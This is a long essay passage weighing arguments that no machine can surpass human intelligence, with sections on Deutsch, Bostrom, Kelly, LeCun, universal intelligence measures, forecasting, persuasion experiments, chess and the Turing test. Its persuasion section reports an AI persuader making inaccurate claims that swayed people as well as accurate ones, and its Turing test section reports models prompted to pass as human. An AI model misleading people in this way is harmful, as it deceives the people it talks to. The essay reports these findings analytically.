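Machines have contributed less to deciding what is worth proving. People chose all the Millennium problems, and they wanted more from a solution than to learn whether a statement was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says that his code is "full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. A machine that introduced a concept that mathematicians adopted, or asked a question that they spent years on, would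 meet a higher standard of originality, which most working mathematicians never meet.

The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem may be a better test of this argument than the half that OpenAI's model solved. Solving it requires proving that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten believes nobody has left work on it comparable to Balaban's, and he guesses a proof is "pretty far off". If a machine found one soon, it would be hard to credit the proof to the people whose work it had read.

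## The argument that nothing can be smarter than a person in kind

Someone can accept that machines have proved theorems that people had been unable to prove and still deny that any machine is smarter than a person. In this view, a machine may work faster and remember more, but no mind can be of a higher kind than ours. Some people believe this because they think the human mind is already universal. Others start from the contradictory premise that no mind is universal, or even general, and reach the similar conclusion that "smarter than a human" has no clear meaning.

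### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, who proposed the universal quantum computer, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to change without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter by a goddess's grief for her absent daughter, but a different goddess with a different sorrow would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but changing that part of the explanation would make it get the seasons wrong.

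Deutsch thinks universality tends to arrive in a jump. A small change to a notation for a few numbers can turn it into a notation for all of them, and he thinks our ancestors' minds made a similar jump. In outline, the link with universal computation is this:

1. Any other mind, alien or artificial, is a physical system, so a universal computer could simulate it.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out every step that such a computer carries out.
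3. Given enough time and paper, a person could therefore work out anything the other mind could.
4. The other mind's only advantages are speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using computers.

Deutsch accepts that machines could think. He expects that someone could write a program that creates explanations, and he would count the result as a person. But he rejects the idea of a mind that is to us as we are to ants. He compares that idea to belief in the supernatural, since it implies that part of the world can't be explained.

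The weak point is "given enough time", because universality determines what a system can compute but not how long it takes. A calculation with 10¹⁸ steps would take a person doing one step a second about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A computer that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish it in under 17 minutes. Both can do the calculation in the sense that matters for universality, but in practice only the computer can finish it.

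Universal systems can also differ enormously in how useful they are. Tally marks are as universal as decimal digits in that both can represent every whole number. But writing a million takes seven decimal digits or a million tally strokes, and that difference in length alone makes tallies impractical for work such as banking.

Computational universality is also common. Any 1950s computer with unlimited storage would have had it, and nobody thinks that would have made the computer as intelligent as a person. Deutsch would agree, because he thinks a universal computer also needs the right program before it can explain anything. But then his conclusion also requires that the ability to explain be all-or-nothing in the same way as the ability to compute, and nobody has proved anything about explanation similar to Turing's proof that universal computing machines exist.

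Step 3 also infers that people can understand whatever they can work out. Suppose a machine understood a theory that no person did, and someone carried out the machine's program by hand. That person would write down the machine's answers without understanding the theory, just as the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese. Deutsch can reply that the person could ask the machine to explain the theory, and that people can take in a good explanation a piece at a time. This reply works for much of science. But people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and there may be true explanations with too many connected parts for anyone to grasp as a whole. The 17-million-line Riemann proof doesn't settle whether such explanations exist, because mathematicians may yet find a shorter version they can understand.

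### Is a difference in degree enough?

Suppose Deutsch is right and machines can differ from us only in speed and memory. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would get through 1,000 years of thought in

1,000 × 365 days / 10,000 = 36.5 days.

The machine would start on 1 January and finish 1,000 years' worth of human thinking on the afternoon of 6 February. A person given the same problem would have had five weeks to think about it, and couldn't catch up by persevering, because nobody lives for 1,000 years. A long line of people, each teaching the next, could eventually do the same thinking, but the machine would still be centuries ahead of them at the end of the winter.

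In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom separates three forms that an intellect far beyond ours might take:

| Form | What it is | Does Deutsch's argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system that does everything a human intellect can, but much faster | No |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system in many general fields | No |
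| Quality | A system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality | Yes, if explanation is all-or-nothing |

Bostrom's case for the third form relies partly on gaps in human abilities. Some people with otherwise normal minds can't recognise a simple tune because they lack something most brains have. He suggests that there may be other talents that no human brain has, and that we don't notice because everyone lacks them. Deutsch could answer that a tone-deaf person can still understand the physics and psychology of music. That is true, but the person won't compose good music, and the claim that nothing can surpass us is about performance as well as understanding.

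The first two forms are enough to refute the upper-bound claim as people usually mean it. When we say that one physicist is more intelligent than another, we mean in degree, not in kind. By Deutsch's account, both are universal explainers, and one is just quicker, remembers more or makes better guesses. A machine could surpass us by having more of the same advantages, unless differences of degree don't count, in which case no human being has ever been more intelligent than another.

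Someone could use Chalmers's distinction between speed and intelligence to defend the argument, insisting that neither speeding up a mind nor adding more minds produces something smarter in kind. But that claim is consistent with a machine that does centuries of physics every month, so it wouldn't give people the security that Turing thought they wanted.

Bostrom also argues that the three forms could lead to one another. A fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, could spend its extra time designing a mind of higher quality, if one is possible. Deutsch would deny that such a mind is possible, but his argument gives no reason to think people would remain in charge of the search.

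### Kelly's five objections

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, starts from the opposite premise. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, written in 2017, he argues that the human mind isn't general at all, but one specialised kind of mind among a vast number of possible kinds. He makes five objections to the idea of a superhuman AI that takes over:

| Objection | Kelly's main reason |
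|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. | Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. |
| People don't have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs. | Design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything does nothing best. |
| Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials. | Systems that can compute the same things may take very different amounts of time. |
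| No dimension of intelligence is infinite. | Temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits. |
| Intelligence is only one factor in progress. | Curing cancer takes experiments as well as thought. |

The third objection is a good reply to Deutsch. Kelly points out that universal computers are equivalent only if we ignore limits on time and memory, which every real system has. He concludes that a mind made of silicon would think differently from ours. But the same point means silicon might do some kinds of thinking faster than tissue, so his point doesn't favour people.

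Kelly's fifth objection is to "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. The machine that did 1,000 years of thinking in 36.5 days would still have only 36.5 days to grow cells or test a drug on patients. It could plan its experiments better and learn more from each one, but it couldn't make the cells divide 10,000 times as fast. The objection is sound, but it limits what a more intelligent machine could achieve without showing that a machine can't be more intelligent. The limit also matters much less in mathematics, where proofs don't require laboratory experiments.

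In arguing for the fourth objection, Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" but gives no reason to think we are. Everything he says about finite quantities could be true even if the limit were far above us. A reader of another essay compared this kind of argument to saying that no machine can be faster than a person because nothing exceeds the speed of light. The question is also hard to reconcile with the first objection, since there can't be a single maximum without a scale to measure it on. Kelly notices this difficulty but doesn't address it.

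The remaining claims are that intelligence has no single scale and that no mind is general. Kelly supports the first by pointing out that squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns. Squirrels exceed people in that respect, and he expects machines to exceed us in many more. He predicts minds that are "extra-human" instead of superhuman, and says that no single machine will do everything better than we do. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about whether one machine could have all those advantages together.

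### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told a podcast there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that people only seem general to themselves and that, for example, "we suck" at chess because we can't explore many lines of play quickly or remember them all.

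Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

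LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They use "universal intelligence" to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis to mean by "general intelligence" the ability to adapt to any computable task. They say people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, limited time, memory and attention would let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

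A small calculation shows how tiny the fraction is. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules that answer yes or no to each string. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise its 1,024 answers. People don't notice that they are bad at such problems because they have no reason to try them.

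LeCun and his co-authors are right about this, but it is a strange standard for generality, because no machine could do well on most patternless problems either, except by memorising, and hardly anyone cares about such problems. Hassabis is right that people can learn a very wide range of things their ancestors never needed. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how wide a range counts as "general".

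Neither Hassabis's position nor LeCun's supports the claim that human intelligence is an upper bound. Hassabis roughly shares Deutsch's premise that people are general, but he thinks machines can be general too. LeCun, like Kelly, denies that people are general, and he infers that intelligence could go far beyond ours. Goldfeder and colleagues write that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

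### No free lunch

Kelly's point about trade-offs has a mathematical relative. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published what they called "no free lunch" theorems. They considered methods that search for good options by trying one after another, never trying the same one twice. Let f be a problem, which assigns a score to every option, and let d be the list of scores a method has found after m tries. For any two methods a and b,

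Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. If every problem counts equally, then, no method does better than any other on average. A method that does well on some problems pays for it on the rest.

Prediction works in a similar way. Suppose someone sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits. The rule "the third digit will be the same as the second" is right for four of them, and the rule "it will be different" is right for the other four, so the two rules tie if all eight sequences count equally. But if each digit matches the one before it 80 per cent of the time, the first rule is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent.

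The theorems therefore depend on giving equal weight to every possible problem, including a huge majority with no structure that anyone could learn. The real world has patterns that can be learned, such as that unsupported cups fall and winter follows autumn. A reader replying to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel pointed out that if the theorems meant no machine could be better than a person at real problems, they would also mean no person could be better than a lizard.

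Hoel had used the theorems in a 2017 essay against superintelligence, which he later updated in The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that they cover all possible problems, however likely each one is, so he relies on a looser principle, that improving a mind for some problems makes it worse at others. He compares a superintelligence with an organism that is fitter than every other organism in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says that anyone can define such an organism but that it couldn't exist.

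He is probably right about the creature. But to be more intelligent than people, a machine only has to be better than us, and we aren't the best at everything either. A system has to give up some of one ability to gain more of another only when it is already as good as its resources allow. Suppose the available resources allow any scores on two tasks that add up to 100 or less. A machine that scores 100 on one task must score zero on the other. But a machine that scores 50 on both stays within the limit and still beats a person who scores 10 on both. Machines don't share the brain's limits on size and energy, so there is no reason to expect them to face the same trade-offs at the same level.

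Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. The argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. A child who learns to add with carrying can do any of infinitely many sums without learning each one separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can also do harm when they compete for the network's capacity.

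They make a stronger case for specialists on practical grounds. A system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to beat the best protein-folding system unless it contains a specialist part for proteins. Many current models send different inputs to different specialised parts. Kelly himself, borrowing a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, describes human minds as societies of minds. If a society of specialists counts as one mind in a person, it should also count as one in a machine, so having specialised parts would not prevent a machine from being a single mind that surpasses us.

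Hoel has partly changed his view. He wrote in an update that single systems can now do well at many tasks, and that he expects to see general AI equivalent to people in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Comparing minds without a single scale

Kelly's animals show that some minds are hard to rank, but it doesn't follow that every pair is. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon against a rival is the better decathlete, however the judges weigh running against throwing. In symbols, if x₁, x₂ and so on are one agent's scores and y₁, y₂ and so on are another's, and every xᵢ is greater than yᵢ, then

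Σ wᵢxᵢ > Σ wᵢyᵢ

for any positive weights wᵢ. There is no need to agree on the weights, or even to believe that one set is correct. If a machine did better than every person at every cognitive task that people care about, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning.

This is a demanding condition, and no machine meets it yet. But under it, Kelly's first objection becomes a prediction that machines will always lack some ability people have, and he would need to say which ability and why. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less demanding, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest rather than every one.

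Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further and defined a single scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, including a person pressing keys. An environment sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is to always guess one head, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

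They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including the probabilities of any random events, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to receive in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
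- K(μ) measures how complex the environment is. It is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. It halves with every extra digit, so an environment that takes 10 digits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

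The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. If every possible continuation counted equally, 10 would be no better a guess than 58, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Legg and Hutter's weights favour 10, so agents that find simple patterns score higher.

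Broader ability gives a higher score on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude learner that just keeps statistics on which actions have worked would score higher.

### Where the scale ends

The highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. But a program could in principle hold a table of AIXI's first million choices, or first billion, and with a long enough table it would score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. So if people fall short of the maximum at all, some program would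 outscore them, and they presumably do fall short, because they forget things and miss patterns. Nobody could build such a table, but the definition doesn't rule out a more practical machine that also outscores people.

Hoel says that Einstein would score pretty low, because most possible problems are things people are bad at, such as finding two pixels of exactly the same colour on a television screen. This doesn't follow, since the measure gives most problems little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for the opposite reason. Almost all environments need more than 100 digits to specify, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that need 100 or fewer. An agent could therefore get a good score by handling simple environments well, even if it is poor at the complicated ones that people find interesting.

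*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It endorses the link between intelligence and success in making decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights depend.

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a reference machine, and the scores depend on that choice. A program for one universal machine will run on another if preceded by a translating program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of digits to K. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. The addition matters more here than in many other uses of K because K is in the exponent of an environment's weight. If the translating program is 100 digits long, the weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

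Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, chose the weights so that one environment counts for far more than the others. In that environment, an agent that ever departs from a chosen behaviour gets no reward from then on. The behaviour can be as stupid as pressing the same key forever. An AIXI built on these weights will keep pressing the key as long as it expects more than a tiny reward for doing so. With suitable weights, Leike and Hutter could bring the score of any computable behaviour arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the score of the original AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

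If human behaviour is computable, somebody could therefore choose a reference machine that ranks people very near the top. That ranking would not be evidence that people are the most intelligent things possible, because somebody could do the same for a program that presses one key. The obvious remedy is to allow only natural reference machines, such as those that can translate to and from some standard machine with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the same problem then arises in choosing the standard machine.

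Comparing agents one environment at a time avoids the choice of weights, as in the decathlon, but it doesn't work across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do better than another in some of them without doing worse in others. Any way of behaving, however intelligent, does badly in some environment. Legg and Hutter's paper gives an example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time, but on the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

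Anyone comparing people with machines must first choose which tasks matter. People already make this choice when they compare one another. For example, they judge a surgeon by how patients fare in the actual world, and ignore possible worlds in which the same skills would harm patients. A defender of the upper-bound claim can dispute a particular list of tasks, but would have to apply the same list to people.

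## The argument that people already perform near the limit

How far a machine can surpass people at a task also depends on how close the best people already are to the best possible performance. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine will be much better at it than a competent adult. No person or machine can beat chance at calling fair coin tosses. Some writers think many important tasks are like these, because the results depend mostly on luck or on facts that nobody has. If so, machines may catch up with the best people at these tasks but can't get far ahead of them.

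### The error nobody can remove

Forecasting is the clearest example. The Brier score measures a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event's true chance is 0.7. The expected scores for three forecasts are:

- Saying 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Saying 0.6: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22
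- Saying 0.5: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error. Someone who says 0.6 and is off by ten percentage points scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster, so no machine could beat that person by more than that.

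But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose an expert gives 0.7 to a hundred events and 70 of them happen. Her forecasts look perfect, and her average score is 0.21. Now suppose a more thorough researcher could have sorted the events into fifty with a chance of 0.9 and fifty with a chance of 0.5. That researcher would expect to score 0.09 on the first fifty and 0.25 on the rest, an average of 0.17. The expert's score is the same whether or not anyone could have sorted the events this way, so we can't use it to judge how close she is to the limit.

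### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the argument in a testable form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think machines far outperform people at chess because people are slow, but that speed doesn't matter in most areas. They expect few real-world cognitive tasks to resemble chess. They say that in many other tasks, unavoidable error is high and people already perform close to the limit.

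They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that both predictions needed to be more precise, because it wasn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human ability includes tools. Our bodies and brains have hardly changed since prehistory, but technology has given us the power to alter the climate. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

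That comparison suits their purpose, which is to ask whether people can keep control of AI. It doesn't support the upper-bound claim, which is about whether the machine is better than the person, because it counts the machine's ability as the person's own. Someone with a chess engine can always play as well as the engine by copying its moves, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person in such a team can hardly do better than that. By their standard, a machine could never be ahead at any task where people have time to copy its answer, however good it became. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely.

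### Chollet on surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, gave a different reason for expecting limits in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence "situational". He argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve little more. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that a system can improve itself, but said that improving one part soon makes another part the bottleneck.

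Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

Each of them is partly right. People in 2017 could do far more than people in 1517 with much the same brains, so surroundings matter a great deal. But a chimpanzee raised in a house full of books doesn't learn to read them, so brains matter too. If much of human intelligence is stored in our civilisation, a machine that has read most of what people have written can draw on it as well. Chollet's point about bottlenecks, like Thorstad's, is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that progress will stop at the human level.

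If his claim that surroundings are the main limit is true, a machine with roughly the same information as an expert shouldn't do much better than the expert. Narayanan and Kapoor's two tasks are good places to check this.

### Persuasion in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

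The human persuaders had plenty of help and good reasons to try hard. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

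| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with the unrelated chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

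The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average.

The best people achieved only about two thirds of the shift that the AI did, so they were well below the limit, at least in typed conversation. Nobody knows how much more was possible.

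The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that slowness holds people back in few tasks besides chess, but persuasion by text appears to be one of them. The tie also suggests that the AI was no better than a champion debater at choosing what to say in fifty words, though people outside the experiment have no reason to slow the AI down.

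Part of the gap may also come from the rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, so debaters couldn't paste in arguments they had prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people simple tools of this kind. People might also have an advantage in speech, or when persuading a friend.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Some of the extra claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So the results show that the AI is good at changing minds, but not that it is good at finding the truth.

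Most of the effect also wore off. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

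These experiments don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interests, and in their essay they had already dismissed tests that use small charitable gifts, because people often give to charity anyway. A proper test would involve something like persuading people to give up their savings, which no ethics committee would allow. But the experiments do count against the broader idea behind the prediction, that nothing could be much more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

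### Forecasting in 2026

People and AI are closer in forecasting. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would pass its community's combined forecast by April and the professionals by the middle of 2027. That summer Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the top professionals. People had just taken the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, and Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer one.

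According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in a forecasting contest on 5 September, ahead of all but two of the human entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The finishing order doesn't show how big the lead was, and luck plays a large part because the cup has only about fifty questions a season. If every event had a true chance of 0.7 and the outcomes were independent, someone who always said 0.6 would still beat someone who always said 0.7 about 22 per cent of the time over fifty questions. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best, and the cup doesn't test forecasts several years ahead.

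Other evidence points to a tie. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters in July. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by highly accurate people known as superforecasters, doubts that this shows independent skill. Its *Not So Fast* points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. A system that copies market prices can be as accurate as the market but not more accurate. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, it did no better than the market.

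On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has matched the best people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The evidence gives weaker support to their view of tools. Many human forecasters already use AI for research, so the winning bot may have beaten people who were using AI themselves.

People also still seem to be better than AI at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the stock market. The experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

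Narayanan and Kapoor list their most important essays up to August 2026 in *At a glance*, and none of the titles suggests a response to either result. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan defended their broader thesis that AI will take decades to transform the economy. That thesis depends mainly on how slowly institutions adopt new technology, so it could be right even if both predictions failed.

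### Chess and the signs of room

Nobody could mistake the results in chess for a tie. Magnus Carlsen's highest official rating, 2882, is the best any person has achieved, while lists that rate engines by their games against each other put the strongest above 3,600. For a player rated D points below an opponent, the expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With a rating gap of 720 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 0.016 points per game against the engine, or about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because engines and people seldom play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

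Chess probably has a ceiling too. The best engines draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from lopsided positions to get decisive results. But it is far above any human player, and the champions of the 1980s had no way to know how far.

One sign that people could do better at a task is that they have access to everything that decides the result. Both chess players can see the whole position, so a loss always means that somebody could have chosen better moves. Election forecasters lack some of the information they need, because the result depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Weather forecasting falls in between. Hindustan Times reports that chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts no better than chance beyond about 15 days, but within that period better measurements and faster computers can still help.

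Another sign of room for improvement is that more effort keeps producing better results. Extra thinking time improves people's play in chess but not in roulette. If combining several experts' answers gives a more accurate answer than each expert's own, at least some of their individual error was avoidable. These signs can show that people are below the limit, but their absence is weaker evidence that people have reached it, since they may have stopped improving only because they all use the same methods.

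By these standards, forecasting has less room for improvement than chess. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* describes a study of American football, baseball and film revenues in which prediction markets beat simple polls and statistical models by only a very small margin. Its author, who worked on the study, expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting, but not much better. He thinks this has little bearing on superintelligence, just as a machine's failure to beat children at a board game of pure luck would reassure nobody. He expects machines to get far ahead of people at most other things, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that mathematics is one of them.

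The upper-bound claim follows from irreducible error only if people are near the limit at everything that matters, and chess shows that they aren't near it everywhere.

### Small edges, repeated

Even where there is little room, a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who can use it many times. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 pence that pays £1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 0.7. A bettor who knows this starts with £100 and puts a quarter of her money on each of a series of such contracts. Each win multiplies her money by 7/6 and each loss multiplies it by 3/4. After a hundred independent bets with the expected 70 wins, she has

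£100 × (7/6)⁷⁰ × (3/4)³⁰ ≈ £867.

Her forecasts are only 0.01 better than the market's on the Brier score.

One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although Preseen didn't finish in the top five of the summer cup. People hear about winners more than losers, so one large gain is weak evidence of accuracy. Diligence also explains a good deal of the gain, because an AI can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each one.

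Persuasion could work the same way. A lead of a point or two that lasts for months is hardly noticeable in one voter, but a campaign could run millions of conversations at once without hiring debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop listening.

The advantage can also run out with repeated use. Alexander asked the Kalshi winner whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again in another seven months, which would have made him more than $100 billion. The winner said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's bots were now competing for the rest.

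## What behaviour and test scores can show about thinking

Chess ratings, forecasting scores and proofs show what a machine does. Much of the disagreement about thinking machines is about whether any performance, however good, could show that a machine thinks. Turing proposed the imitation game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and machines can now win it.

### Passing Turing's test

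In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version of the game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. The journal PNAS published the study in May 2026. According to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*, 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part in five-minute conversations. The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

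The researchers sometimes prompted the models to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture. With this persona, GPT-4.5 convinced the interrogator that it was the human 73 per cent of the time, and LLaMa-3.1 did so 56 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa-3.1 (Rao, 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test*). ELIZA convinced the interrogator 23 per cent of the time.

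If interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the human, the machine would score 50 per cent. A score of 73 per cent means they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

Even without the persona, interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 only 64 per cent of the time, which meets Turing's prediction of no more than 70 per cent. ELIZA, which mostly picks out key words and turns them into questions, missed that threshold by just seven points. This makes the threshold no use for detecting thought, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was never Turing's criterion.

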